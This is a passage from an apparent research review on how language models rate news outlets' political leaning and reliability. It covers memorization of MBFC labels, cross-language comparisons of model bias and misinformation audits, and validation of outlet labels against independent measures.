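It doesn't take much judgement to reach a high score if recall is good. Suppose that a model recalls the published label for a share r of the outlets and gets a share j of the others right. Then

agreement = r + (1 − r) × j

LLaMA 3 70B predicted leaning from the outlet's name alone with 87.4% accuracy. A model that recalled four out of five MBFC labels and guessed the rest from three options would agree with MBFC 86.7% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × ⅓).

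Two results also suggest that models have not simply memorized MBFC's pages. MBFC publishes leaning and factuality together, so a model that had memorized its entries should do about equally well on both, but LLaMA 3 70B did much better on leaning. GPT-4 returned no rating for most of the outlets in Hernandes and Corsi's list, although MBFC had rated all of them.

Yang and Menczer suggest that models summarise descriptions of outlets from their training data. This would explain why models from different companies agree with each other more than with the experts. Together with some memory of the rating sites, it also seems the most likely explanation for most of the results here. A model's rating would then reflect the outlet's reputation in whatever people have written about it. Such a rating would be more than a copy of MBFC's, but not an independent check on it, since MBFC's own pages may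 be among the descriptions.

### Tests that separate the two

*The explanation makes sense* hid the outlet's name, but this doesn't rule out recall, because a model may recognise the outlet's style or the article itself. Ceron and colleagues found that three datasets used to train language models contained articles from the news outlets they studied, and that about 80% to 86% of those articles came from left-leaning outlets. Researchers can ask the model to name each article's outlet and report separate scores for the articles where it fails.

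Swapping outlet names measures the effect of the name directly. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same meaning, attached a different outlet to each, and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the content would choose each outlet about half the time. Several models, especially the larger ones, strongly and consistently preferred certain outlets, and telling them to ignore the source mostly didn't work. When the models chose between real articles from AllSides, the source mattered more than the content.

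The effect depends on the model recognising the source. GPT-4.1 Nano chose stories attributed to "Associated Press Fact Check" 80% of the time, but only 53% when they were labelled with the organisation's X handle, @apfactcheck.

Khan and colleagues tested judgements of quality, but outlet names also affect judgements of leaning. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, learning that a video came from Newsmax was enough to change a model's label to "conservative". Wire reports would work well for a test that swaps outlet names, because several outlets publish the same text. The Washington Examiner and ABC News both published the AP's report from Panama, so a researcher could show a model that text under either name without inventing a source, and any difference between the two labels would come from the name.

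Another test uses outlets that received their first MBFC rating after the model's training data ended. The model can't have memorised those ratings. If it agrees with MBFC much less on these outlets than on older entries, recall probably explains the difference. The outlets in the two groups need to be similar in size and country, because newly rated outlets are often obscure and a model would do worse on them anyway. The model also needs to run without web search, or it can look the ratings up.

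Outlets whose ratings have changed can help show whether a model is repeating ratings from its training data. AllSides moved The Bulwark from "Lean Right" to "Left" in February 2026. If a model trained before the change rates the site as left-leaning, it can't have got that from AllSides' rating. If it rates the site "Lean Right", it may be repeating the old rating. One outlet isn't enough to tell, but a list of 50 such changes would be a good test.

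Researchers can test whether a model is guessing by asking it to rate invented outlets. The correct response to a made-up name such as "Liberty Eagle Dispatch" is that the model has no information, and a model that answers "right" is going by the words in the name. Yang and Menczer came close to this test when they checked 200 sites and found that models rated real sites they had failed to identify. Researchers can also attach invented names to real articles, so that the prompt looks the same as in an ordinary test but the outlet has no reputation for the model to draw on.

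### When disagreement counts as a mistake

Studies that use MBFC as the answer key count every departure from it as an error by the model, even when the model's rating is defensible and human raters disagree about the outlet. GPT-4, for example, rated The Economist center-right, with the explanation that it generally supports free markets but takes some socially liberal positions. Hernandes and Corsi note that MBFC puts the magazine in the center, while AllSides and Ad Fontes have it leaning slightly left.

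The problem is more serious when the disagreements follow a pattern. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models the text of 2,302 news homepages and asked whether each site was reliable. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it rates unreliable. They did worse on reliable sites, and all three wrongly labelled right-leaning ones "unreliable" much more often than left-leaning or center sites.

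Loru and colleagues interpret this as models misjudging outlets according to their politics. They may well be right, since the words the models gave as reasons for an "unreliable" rating included many right-leaning terms. But a homepage lacks much of what NewsGuard checks, such as whether a site corrects its errors, so the models had to rely on tone. NewsGuard could also be too generous to some of these sites. We can't tell these explanations apart from a comparison of only two raters.

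Sapienza University's *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models* summarises a later version of the study. It reports that models reached verdicts similar to the experts' by relying on word associations instead of critical reasoning. If the evidence for this is the keywords that models listed, it is limited, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

Yang and Menczer measure political bias by subtracting the experts' score from the model's, and they find that seven of the nine models favour left-leaning outlets. But if the experts were too generous to right-leaning outlets, an accurate model would show the same "liberal bias". *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models that process both images and text judge news brands, is more careful because it treats agreement with MBFC as alignment with one professional standard, not as accuracy.

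Counting disagreement as error also affects how people improve models. A developer who keeps adjusting a model until it matches MBFC ends up with a copy of MBFC. That copy may help extend MBFC's approach to outlets MBFC hasn't reviewed, but it can't provide a second opinion on MBFC's ratings, and it will apply the same US-centred criteria to a newspaper in Poland.

Researchers who use a model as a rater should report the share of outlets it left unrated alongside its score on the rest. They should also list the outlets on which the model and the rating site disagree, and have people judge a sample of these without seeing either rating. People should judge some outlets on which the two agree as well, because a mistake that the model learned from the site will look like a correct answer.

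## Comparing a model's leaning and accuracy across languages

Researchers also ask whether a model itself leans further left in German than in English, or repeats more false claims in Chinese. They have measured leaning by classifying news articles the model writes, by asking it whether it agrees with political statements, and by labeling the positions it takes in writing tasks. A gap between two languages may come from the model, the translation of the prompts, or the tool that scores the answers.

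### Classifying the news a model writes

To find out where ChatGPT and Google's Bard would stand politically if they were newspapers, España-Bonet built the corpus of 1.2 million newspaper articles described earlier. Each training article got its outlet's label, which was either left or right, with no center. The labels came from AllSides, Media Bias/Fact Check, Political Watch or, failing those, Wikipedia. España-Bonet removed boilerplate, kept articles on topics such as government, the economy and international news, and fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa into four classifiers, one each for English, German and Spanish and one trained on all three languages.

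España-Bonet then had the chatbots write a newspaper article on each of 101 hand-translated subjects, such as abortion and housing prices. The table shows the share of articles that each classifier labeled left. The six newspapers were not in the training data.

| Articles | Classifier for that language | Multilingual classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Slate (US, left) | 82% | 81% |
| The National Pulse (US, right) | 11% | 7% |
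| My Heimat (Germany, left) | 87% | 65% |
| Preußische Allgemeine Zeitung (Germany, right) | 71% | 65% |
| Mundo Obrero (Spain, left) | 55% | 61% |
| El Diestro (Spain, right) | 12% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, English, February 2023 | 75% | 93% |
| ChatGPT, English, May 2023 | 26% | 40% |
| ChatGPT, English, August 2023 | 54% | 85% |
| ChatGPT, German, May 2023 | 96% | 65% |
| ChatGPT, Spanish, May 2023 | 25% | 26% |
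| Bard, English, August 2023 | 57% | 75% |
| Bard, German, August 2023 | 82% | 82% |
| Bard, Spanish, August 2023 | 74% | 35% |

España-Bonet concludes that ChatGPT's leaning in English and Spanish moved from left to right and then to neutral, and that Bard leaned left in every language tested, including Catalan.

The German results are the weakest. The German classifier labelled 71% of the articles in a right-wing newspaper as left, so its 96% figure for ChatGPT's articles is weak evidence that they lean left. España-Bonet attributes the problem to the small number of German newspapers in the corpus (12, against 47 American ones) and also ran the English classifier on the German texts. The English classifier put both German newspapers on the correct side and labelled 60% of ChatGPT's May articles as left. The share of these 101 articles labelled left is therefore 96%, 65% or 60%, depending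 on the classifier.

Bard's Spanish articles lean left according to one classifier and right according to the other. This 39-point difference is larger than the biggest gap between Bard's languages when each language has its own classifier (25 points). A second set of Spanish articles gave a similar split (74% and 44%).

España-Bonet also gave Bard a political questionnaire. Bard's economic scores were left of center in all four languages, ranging from −5.75 in Spanish to −8.00 in German on a scale from −10 to +10. These scores support the Spanish classifier over the multilingual one, although a chatbot's questionnaire answers may not match the leaning of the news it writes.

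The classifiers also inherit the problems of outlet labels. About 35% of the American articles collected from left-labelled outlets came from AP, NPR, ABC, CBS and NBC, while the right-labelled outlets include Breitbart, The Gateway Pundit and InfoWars. A classifier trained on these articles may learn to associate ordinary newsroom prose with the left, and it would then rate a chatbot that writes like a news agency as left-leaning on any subject.

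A change in the format of the articles could also be mistaken for a change in political leaning. The May version of ChatGPT wrote longer articles, with blanks for the author's name, the date and the city. España-Bonet showed that length was an unlikely cause of the apparent move to the right, but that check does not rule out the new layout as a cause.

### Asking a model whether it agrees

The Political Compass Test is a public questionnaire of 62 statements. The answers place a person, or a model, on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

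Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass Test to seven open models in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the instruction. English answers tended to be the most libertarian-left, especially from larger models, while Turkish and Slovenian answers were often nearer the center or further right. Of the 91 possible language pairs, 53 differed significantly on the social axis and 44 on the economic axis in the largest Aya-Expanse model, compared with 16 and 13 in the smallest Qwen model.

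Each of these tests compares 11 scores per language, one for each wording of the instruction. A significant result means that the gap holds across wordings, but it doesn't show that the gap would appear with other political statements, because all the scores come from the same 62 statements.

Missing answers are another problem. The economic score uses only 17 statements, so a few missing answers can change it noticeably. Llama 3.1 8B's average for statements without a usable answer was 0.5 in English and 29.3 in Russian. Gurgurov and colleagues call these numbers percentages in the text and counts in the table. They are probably counts, because one missing answer in 11 runs would produce an entry such as "0.1 ± 0.3". If so, the model failed to answer 47% of the statements in Russian.

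*Bias Beyond Borders* (Nadeem, Seth and colleagues, 2026) used the same questionnaire in far more languages. It reports a DeepSeek model's average score in each of 32 languages, on a scale from −10 (left or libertarian) to +10 (right or authoritarian). The averages run from −2.49 in Portuguese to +2.62 in Zulu. The 95% intervals are wide because there are only 62 statements per language. The English average is −1.10, with an interval from −2.07 to −0.04. The interval includes zero in 18 of the 32 languages, so the model may have no leaning in those.

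Nadeem and colleagues use a classifier to rate how far the model's reply agrees with each statement. The score is the classifier's confidence multiplied by 10 for a strong answer or 5 for a moderate one, with a minus sign for disagreement. But agreement is sometimes the left-wing answer, as with the statement, one of 62, that globalisation should serve humanity before corporations. If they did not reverse the sign for such statements, their score measures how readily the model agrees.

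Three South African languages, Zulu, Xhosa and Tsonga, have the three highest averages, all above 1.8, while Afrikaans is at −1.04. The model has probably seen much less text in the first three than in Afrikaans. This might explain the gap, because a model may agree with a statement it only partly understands.

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, found almost no differences in models' political opinions between English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They used 239 statements from European voting advice websites, which help voters find the party closest to their views. They first tested whether 15 models gave stable answers when the wording changed, and dropped the nine that failed more than half of the tests. Among the remaining six, no language differed significantly from English in overall leaning. There were exceptions on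 single issues, with German, Spanish and Italian answers favouring environmental protection more than English ones did.

Similar answers across languages could be a coincidence, so Weeber and colleagues trained two of the models to give more left-wing or right-wing answers, using only English party manifestos. The models' answers shifted in all five languages. This is good evidence that these models do not have a separate political leaning for each Western language.

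### Why the questionnaire results differ

The two studies disagree much less when compared on the same languages. For the five languages that Weeber and colleagues studied, Nadeem and colleagues report scores between −1.10 and −0.03, and all five intervals overlap. The large gaps involve languages such as Zulu, Persian and Thai.

In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern without a questionnaire. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, then had each model rate how favourable its own descriptions were. The results in English, French and Spanish were strongly correlated, while those in Arabic, Chinese and Russian differed from them. In Russian, for instance, the models were relatively positive about people who favour Russia or the Soviet Union.

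The choice of model explains less, because two of the questionnaire studies tested Llama 3.1 8B and got different results. Weeber and colleagues found no significant differences between languages on any issue, while Gurgurov and colleagues found 19 pairs of languages that differed on the social axis. But Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support eight of the 14 languages in Gurgurov and colleagues' larger study, including Russian, Turkish and Slovenian, so some of the 19 gaps may reflect the model's poor understanding of those languages.

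Weeber and colleagues probably also removed some false gaps between languages by dropping models that change their answers whenever the wording changes, since such models will also differ between languages by chance. But their result therefore applies only to stable models, and people also use unstable ones.

Translation could shift the results in either direction. Gurgurov and colleagues used the questionnaire's own translations of the political statements but machine-translated the instructions around them. An awkward instruction in Slovenian could affect all 62 answers. A slightly stronger verb in one translation can also change an answer from "agree" to "disagree" for reasons unrelated to the model's politics.

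### Coding the positions a model takes

People often ask chatbots to write something but rarely to fill in a questionnaire, so *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) tests models with writing requests in English and Chinese. Lim and Röttger grouped 13,374 news articles by subject and chose 30 issues from American coverage of China and 30 from Chinese coverage of the United States. They phrased each issue three ways and put each phrasing into 100 templates for writing requests, such as a letter to a boss or an outline for a report. In two languages, this makes 36,000 prompts for each model (60 × 3 × 100 × 2). They translated the issues and templates by hand.

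Gemini 2.5 Flash then coded each text on a five-step scale from entirely positive to entirely negative about the issue, with a separate code for refusals. The table gives the percentage of positive texts minus the percentage of negative ones.

| Model | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
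| Llama 3.3 | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
| Qwen 3 | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

All four models, including the two American ones, wrote much more favourably about China-related issues in Chinese. On average, changing the language altered the mix of positions slightly more than switching between American and Chinese models did.

Lim and Röttger also conclude that Chinese prompts make models more critical of the United States. In the table, this is true only of the two Chinese models, while the American models became more positive about US issues when prompted in Chinese. The choice of issues may explain this, because the "US" list includes closer ties between China and Russia in opposition to the United States, so a text that welcomes those ties counts as positive about a US issue.

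These scores are easier to compare between the two countries than left–right positions would be, because "positive about China's approach to COVID-19" means much the same in both languages, while the meaning of "left" varies by country.

To check Gemini, the study's judge, two people coded 250 texts in each language, and a third settled disagreements. Gemini's macro F1 against their codes was 80.9 in English and 80.2 in Chinese, so it was about equally accurate in both. It could still make errors in opposite directions, such as mistaking neutral texts for positive ones in Chinese and for negative ones in English. The researchers could check for this by comparing Gemini's average code with the human average in each language across the 500 hand-coded texts.

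An independent study provides evidence that the Chinese result comes from the models. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues had nine people compare answers about China's leaders and institutions without knowing which prompt language had produced them. The raters judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons.

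Waight and colleagues also tested state media in training data as a possible cause of the gap in commercial chatbots. They found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a large public training dataset closely matched state-coordinated media, then trained Llama 2 13B further on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to Chinese prompts were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The change spread to other languages, mostly those with a similar writing system. The five Western languages share an alphabet, which may help explain why their results were so similar. The experiment shows that state media can shift a model's answers, but not how much of the gap in commercial chatbots is due to state media.

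### Checking accuracy in several languages

Comparisons of a model's accuracy across languages depend on which claims the auditors choose and how they count refusals. Accuracy still seems easier to compare than leaning because a false claim is false in every language.

In the NewsGuard report *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims that favour China. They checked the answers against NewsGuard's own database of debunked claims. When the prompts imitated ordinary users, the chatbots repeated the false claim in 24% of English answers and 33% of Mandarin answers.

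There were 220 such answers in each language, so the gap is about 20 answers. Each claim accounts for 22 answers per language, so a single claim that the chatbots repeated only in Mandarin could produce the whole gap. The figures for individual chatbots are even weaker evidence. Lin and Blachez report that Meta AI was 2.5 times as likely to repeat a false claim in Mandarin, but the difference is between five of 20 answers in Mandarin and two of 20 in English. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English.

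The subject of a claim made more difference than the language. Chatbots repeated 35% of the claims about Taiwan and 20% of those about the West. Because every claim favoured China, the audit doesn't show whether chatbots are less accurate in Mandarin in general. Claims that spread mainly in English might give the opposite result.

An earlier audit covered seven languages and ten chatbots. NewsGuard's *AI’s Multilingual Failure* (2025) gives these failure rates:

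| Russian | Chinese | Spanish | German | English | Italian | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55.0% | 51.3% | 48.0% | 43.3% | 43.0% | 38.7% | 34.3% |

Chatbots did worse in English than in Italian and French, although NewsGuard announced that they spread misinformation more readily in languages other than English. The failure rate in NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025) includes non-responses as well as false claims, so the 51.3% for Chinese can't be compared with the 33% for Mandarin in 2026 to show improvement.

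The way an audit counts refusals can reverse its ranking of languages. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) found that Microsoft's Copilot applied its restrictions on election questions significantly better in English than in German or Dutch. Suppose Copilot declines a question in English but answers it correctly in German. English will score worse if the audit counts refusals as failures. But if the German answer is false and the audit counts only false claims, English will score better. Auditors should report correct answers, false answers and refusals separately.

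NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, since it sells its ratings and its database of false claims to AI companies. It warns in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that repeating an audit weeks later will probably give different results, so all languages should be tested at the same time.

NewsGuard attributes the Mandarin gap to the sources chatbots find in each language. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) supports this with data from real users' conversations. Of the citations to a country's own outlets, 16.7% went to state-controlled media when the user wrote in the national language, compared with 6.0% when the user wrote in English. But people who write in Mandarin may also ask different questions from people who write in English, which may explain some of the gap.

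Other tests compare how models judge the same claim in two languages. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) tested eight models on claims known to be true or false, drawn from fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts. Of the claims the models judged correctly in English, they got 15.7% wrong in the other language.

That figure overstates the loss of accuracy, because models also get some claims right in other languages that they get wrong in English. The study's remedy raised accuracy in the other languages from 72.7% to 75.7% and closed about three-quarters of the gap, which implies that accuracy in English was about 77%. If so, the models' answers went from right to wrong on about 12% of all claims and from wrong to right on about 8%, a net loss of about 4 points.

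The remedy shifts and rotates the model's internal numbers for one language to line up with those for English, without adding any new facts. Since this recovers most of the lost accuracy, the models must already have contained much of the knowledge without using it. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of the field, similarly reports that models often judge claims more accurately after translation into English, even when the sources are not in English.

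*SWORD* (2026) found far larger gaps when it tested whether models would reject false versions of facts from Wikidata, a public database. Models with similar scores on ordinary questions did up to 28 percentage points worse in East Asian languages than in Western ones. The test used general facts, so the result may not carry over to politics.

In the broadest audit of news answers, EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed four assistants in 14 languages instead of using a list of claims. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem and 20% had major problems with accuracy. This is strong evidence that these problems aren't confined to one language, but weaker evidence for ranking languages, because differences in strictness between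 newsrooms would produce a gap by themselves. The EBU and BBC want AI developers to publish their own results regularly by language and market.

### Using parallel texts to find the cause

A parallel text is the same text in two languages, preferably translated by a professional. Because the content is the same, a classifier should give both versions the same score. If a classifier labels an AP report on an earthquake neutral in English but left-wing in German translation, the report's politics can't explain the difference.

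| Possible cause of a gap | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Translation of the prompt | Use two independent translations and compare the model's answers |
| The classifier or judge | Score the same texts in both languages |
| The outlet labels | Compare the scores with those of local readers who don't know the outlet |
| The model | See what remains after the other tests |

Translators can change a text's tone, so it helps to translate in both directions. For each set of texts, subtract the percentage that the classifier calls left in English from the percentage it calls left in German. If c is the classifier's tendency to score German further left and t is the effect of translation, then

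difference for texts first written in English = c + t

difference for texts first written in German = c − t

The sign of t changes because the translated version is in German in the first set and in English in the second. Half the sum of the two differences gives c, and half the gap between them gives t. This assumes that translating into German shifts the score by the same amount as translating into English.

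For example, in España-Bonet's results, the English classifier labeled 26% of ChatGPT's English articles from May as left and 60% of its German ones, a gap of 34 points. If the differences for the parallel texts were 18 and 12 points (invented numbers), c would be 15 and t would be 3. ChatGPT wrote the German articles directly, so only c needs subtracting, which would leave 19 points. These could come from the model or from how the subjects in the prompts were translated. Prompting with a second translation of the subjects would test whether the translation matters.

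The parallel texts should resemble the model's articles in subject, style and leaning, because a classifier may label both versions of a court report the same way and still mislabel German opinion columns. The subtraction also fails near the ends of the scale, because a classifier that labels 99% of German articles left can register almost no further shift to the left.

The same method can test a model that rates text. Buyl and colleagues' models wrote and rated their descriptions in the prompt language, so a gap between languages could come from either step. Translating all the descriptions into English and rating them again would show how much of the gap comes from the rating. If the descriptions translated from Russian still get different ratings, the models probably wrote something different in Russian.

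Parallel texts can't show whether a classifier has learned a wrong definition of left and right. If it has learned to treat news-agency prose as left-wing, it may label both versions of the earthquake report left, and the control will show no difference. To test the labels, researchers can train a second classifier on the same kind of articles, labelled by readers as in NewsLean, and see whether the gap in the model's measured leaning between languages stays the same.

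The control doesn't need many texts, because each one is compared with its own translation. If 20% of 200 texts get a different label in the other language, the margin of error for the difference is about 6 points, which is small enough to detect a classifier effect like the 39-point gap between the two scores for Bard's Spanish articles.

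## Checking the labels against independent measures

Parallel texts can show that a classifier treats two languages alike, but not that it learned from correct labels. To test the labels, researchers need to compare them with a measure from a different source. Such comparisons are rare. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 papers that measure social concepts in text and found only one that had properly compared its measure with an independent one.

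### Properties of a good measure

Reliability is whether a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it. For news, this usually means whether two readers give an article the same label. Projected labels are perfectly reliable, but only because everyone copies the same MBFC rating of the Washington Examiner, "right", onto the earthquake report. A more useful test is whether a second MBFC reviewer would have rated the Examiner the same way.

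To test convergent validity, or agreement with a separate measure, a researcher could hide the outlets' names, ask people to label 400 articles, and compare their labels with the projected ones. How closely the two can agree depends on how reliable they are:

highest observable correlation = √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, the observed correlation is capped at √(0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.69. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.55 by this cap gives an estimate of about 0.79 for perfectly reliable measures. Li and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish the reliability of any measure they compare theirs with.

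Discriminant validity means that a measure doesn't mostly reflect something else. A classifier that labels every article about border crossings "right" and every article about climate change "left" has learned to detect topic instead of leaning, and it will mislabel a left-wing column about border crossings. The factuality labels in *SAFARI*'s joint dataset have a similar problem, since leaning predicts so many of them.

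Li and colleagues demonstrate a test for this on Reddit comments. They built a score for how likely a comment is to express gratitude, then tried to predict that score from the comment's topic, length and punctuation. Topic alone explained 78% of the variation. The score still slightly improved predictions of the human labels, from 0.966 to 0.983 on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect, so it contained some information besides topic. Projected labels would fail this test with the outlet as the predictor, because the outlet explains 100% of their variation by construction and they contain no information specific to the article.

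Predictive validity is the ability to predict an outcome outside the dataset. If labels capture leaning, left-wing politicians should link more often to articles labelled left. The most informative comparison is between articles from the same newspaper. Readers' labels might predict which of these articles left-wing politicians link to, but labels projected from the newspaper's rating can't, because they are the same for every article.

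Li and colleagues combine these tests in a Construct Validity Protocol. A construct is something researchers want to measure but can't observe directly, such as political leaning. The protocol has three phases:

1. Define the construct, list the factors that could be mistaken for it, and collect examples that experts agree are high, low or borderline.
2. Design the measure so that those other factors affect it as little as possible.
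3. Report the evidence, with reliability and discriminant validity as the minimum.

For the second phase, they propose counterfactual neutralization. A language model rewrites a text to remove the construct while keeping the topic, and the researcher subtracts the rewritten text's score from the original's. Suppose a classifier gives a right-wing column on immigration a score of 0.8 and its neutral rewrite 0.7. Only 0.1 of the original score then comes from the argument, and the rest comes from the subject or the style. The method could work well for news, but the language model's own leaning could affect its neutral rewrites and therefore the result.

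### The audit of 17 papers

Li and colleagues coded each paper "yes", "partial" or "no" on seven points. A "yes" for convergent validity requires a clear association with a completely independent standard measure at the right unit of analysis. Their example is an ideology score that correlates with politicians' roll-call votes. A weaker comparison, such as one with star ratings, hashtags or outlet categories, counts as "partial".

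The first three columns of the table count papers, and the last two give the codes for two of them.

| | Yes | Partial | No | *SAFARI* | Baly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the construct | 10 | 7 | 0 | Partial | Partial |
| Face and content validity | 6 | 11 | 0 | Partial | Partial |
| Reliability | 11 | 4 | 2 | Partial | No |
| Convergent validity | 1 | 12 | 4 | No | No |
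| Discriminant validity | 0 | 11 | 6 | No | No |
| Predictive validity | 1 | 3 | 13 | No | No |
| Handling of confounders | 0 | 14 | 3 | No | Partial |

Face and content validity concern whether the measure looks right to people who inspect it, ideally experts. Confounders are other factors, such as topic or house style, that could produce the same result.

Only one paper has a "yes" for convergent validity, and it measures how teachers build on what students say (uptake) rather than anything about news. Even that "yes" may be too generous, because the audit's note mentions only "indicators expected to track uptake", which sounds more like a partial comparison.

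Three of the papers take their leaning labels from outlets, and none of them gets a "yes" on any of the seven points. A 2022 dataset for which annotators read paragraphs of news gets a "yes" on three, for its definition, content and reliability. Researchers who use outlet labels tend to skip these checks, perhaps because they didn't make the labels and see checking them as someone else's responsibility.

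The audit's entry for Baly and colleagues seems to describe the wrong paper. The reference list cites *We Can Detect Your Bias*, which predicts the leaning of articles from AllSides' labels. But the entry is headed "Political Bias and Factuality (Outlets + Social Profiles)", and its notes discuss MBFC's categories. *What was written vs. who read it*, a 2020 paper by Baly and different co-authors, matches that description, and Azizov and colleagues cite it separately. *We Can Detect Your Bias* probably deserves at least "partial" for discriminant validity, because it tested whether its model was recognising outlets and tried to prevent this.

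*SAFARI*'s entry has a smaller mistake. The notes fit *SAFARI*, but the dataset name in the heading is "xMP", which is Lin, Wang and colleagues' 34-language dataset.

Li and colleagues don't report intercoder agreement and leave double-coding to future work, so their audit would get a "no" for reliability under their own rubric. They also chose the 17 papers for their influence, so the counts aren't estimates for the whole field. A second coder would surely change some of the "partial" codes, which cover a wide range of evidence, but the shortage of convergent and predictive evidence is large enough that it would remain after many such changes.

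### Whether *SAFARI*'s AllSides comparison is external validation

The audit counts *SAFARI*'s comparison of AllSides and MBFC labels as partial evidence of reliability, and gives the dataset a "no" for convergent validity. The comparison seems to be evidence of convergent validity rather than reliability, because reliability concerns repeating the same procedure, and AllSides and MBFC are separate organisations with different methods. The audit's rubric also lists outlet categories as partial evidence of convergence. "Partial" would be a fairer code for convergent validity, and would change the totals to one "yes", 13 "partial" and three "no".

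That partial credit applies only to outlets, because AllSides' article labels probably come from its outlet ratings. AllSides warns that an outlet rated "Center" may run biased articles.

Azizov and colleagues could quickly test where the article labels come from, using the data they already have, by counting the outlets whose articles have more than one AllSides label. If almost every outlet has a single label, the labels are outlet ratings. If many outlets have several, and separately rated columnists or opinion pages don't explain the mixture, AllSides has probably been rating individual articles.

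*SAFARI* tests its classifier on AllSides' labels, which come from a different rater than the training labels. This is an external test of the classifier but not of the labels themselves, because a low score could mean that the classifier is wrong, that AllSides is wrong, or that the two place the center at different but reasonable points.

### German newspapers rated in three ways

*Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts* (Schneider, Steuber and colleagues, 2026) provides a better check on outlet ratings. It takes its ratings from Medienkompass, a public platform where 1,148 participants placed 39 newspapers on a scale from 1 (extreme left) to 7 (extreme right). It compares them with MBFC's ratings and with those of nine extensively trained raters from a 2024 University of Mainz study.

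| Compared with Medienkompass | Outlets in both | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBFC, numerical scores | 9 | 0.90 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| MBFC, labels converted to ranks | 19 | 0.95 | 0.87 to 0.98 |
| Nine trained raters | 21 | 0.95 | 0.88 to 0.98 |

The intervals are approximate and are based on the number of outlets. The first is so wide that the 0.90 is weak evidence on its own, but the other two results are strong. Although MBFC's criteria are mainly American, it ranks German newspapers in nearly the same order as German sources do.

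Some of this agreement is easy to achieve because the newspapers range from the left-wing *Jungle World* to the right-wing *Compact*, which almost any method would put at opposite ends. A sample of moderate regional papers would be a harder test and would probably produce lower correlations.

Correlations also can't detect a difference in where raters put the center. Suppose a German source scores five newspapers −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and MBFC scores each of them two points further left. The correlation is 1, but with MBFC's cut-offs, only two of the five newspapers get the same label from both. Schneider and colleagues standardized the scales before comparing them, which removes any such shift. A benchmark builder who needs labels, not just a ranking, should therefore also count how many labels match.

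These correlations compare ratings of newspapers, not of individual articles. Schneider and colleagues write that the "political stance of the articles was unknown" and that they had estimates only for whole newspapers. *Bild*, for example, scores 5.2 on the seven-point scale, which becomes 0.4 on a scale from −1 to +1. If every *Bild* article were at 0.4, or if half were neutral and half at 0.8, the newspaper's rating would be the same, and all three sources could agree perfectly about it.

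Schneider and colleagues' classifier adds some evidence from the articles themselves. They trained it without outlet labels, using parliamentary speeches, the stenographers' record of which parties applauded or objected, and the parties' answers to an official voting-advice questionnaire. They then scored the political articles in 33 newspapers, averaged the scores for each newspaper and compared the averages with Medienkompass. The best model was off by an average of 0.185 on the scale from −1 to +1. They emphasise a lower figure, 0.172, but they got it after adjusting the model to fit these same newspapers, so 0.185 is the fairer test.

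A text-based measure built from parliamentary data gives similar results, which supports the outlet ratings. But it doesn't justify copying those ratings onto individual articles, because averages hide the errors on single texts. If those errors were typically 0.8 but unrelated to each other, the average over 2,500 articles would be off by only about 0.016 (0.8 ÷ √2,500). Individual errors can be large; one of the models gave the anarchist slogan "Property is theft" a score of 0.78, far to the right.

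### Measuring outlets by who shares them

Audience scores don't depend on anyone's judgement of the news. Yang, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *DomainDemo*, matched more than 1.5 million Twitter accounts to US voter records and recorded which websites their owners linked to between 2011 and 2022. This is the score that Yang used in the audit of AI search. Its formula is

score = (R − D) ÷ (R + D)

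where R is the share of Republican users who linked to the website at least once and D is the same share for Democrats. CNN's score is −0.132, which means that Republicans were about 77% as likely as Democrats to link to it. The audit's cut-off of −0.33 for "left-leaning" corresponds to a website that Democrats were about twice as likely to share.

Yang and colleagues compared their scores with seven other measures. The correlations are rank correlations, which compare the order of the outlets.

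| Other measure | Based on | Outlets | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakshy and colleagues | Facebook audiences | 398 | 0.94 |
| Eady and colleagues | Sharing on Twitter | 179 | 0.93 |
| Buntain and colleagues | Facebook audiences | 2,480 | 0.92 |
| MBFC | Reviewers | 2,986 | 0.77 |
| AllSides | AllSides' ratings | 189 | 0.74 |
| AllSides community | Visitors' votes | 189 | 0.61 |
| Robertson and colleagues | Paid online workers | 358 | 0.49 |

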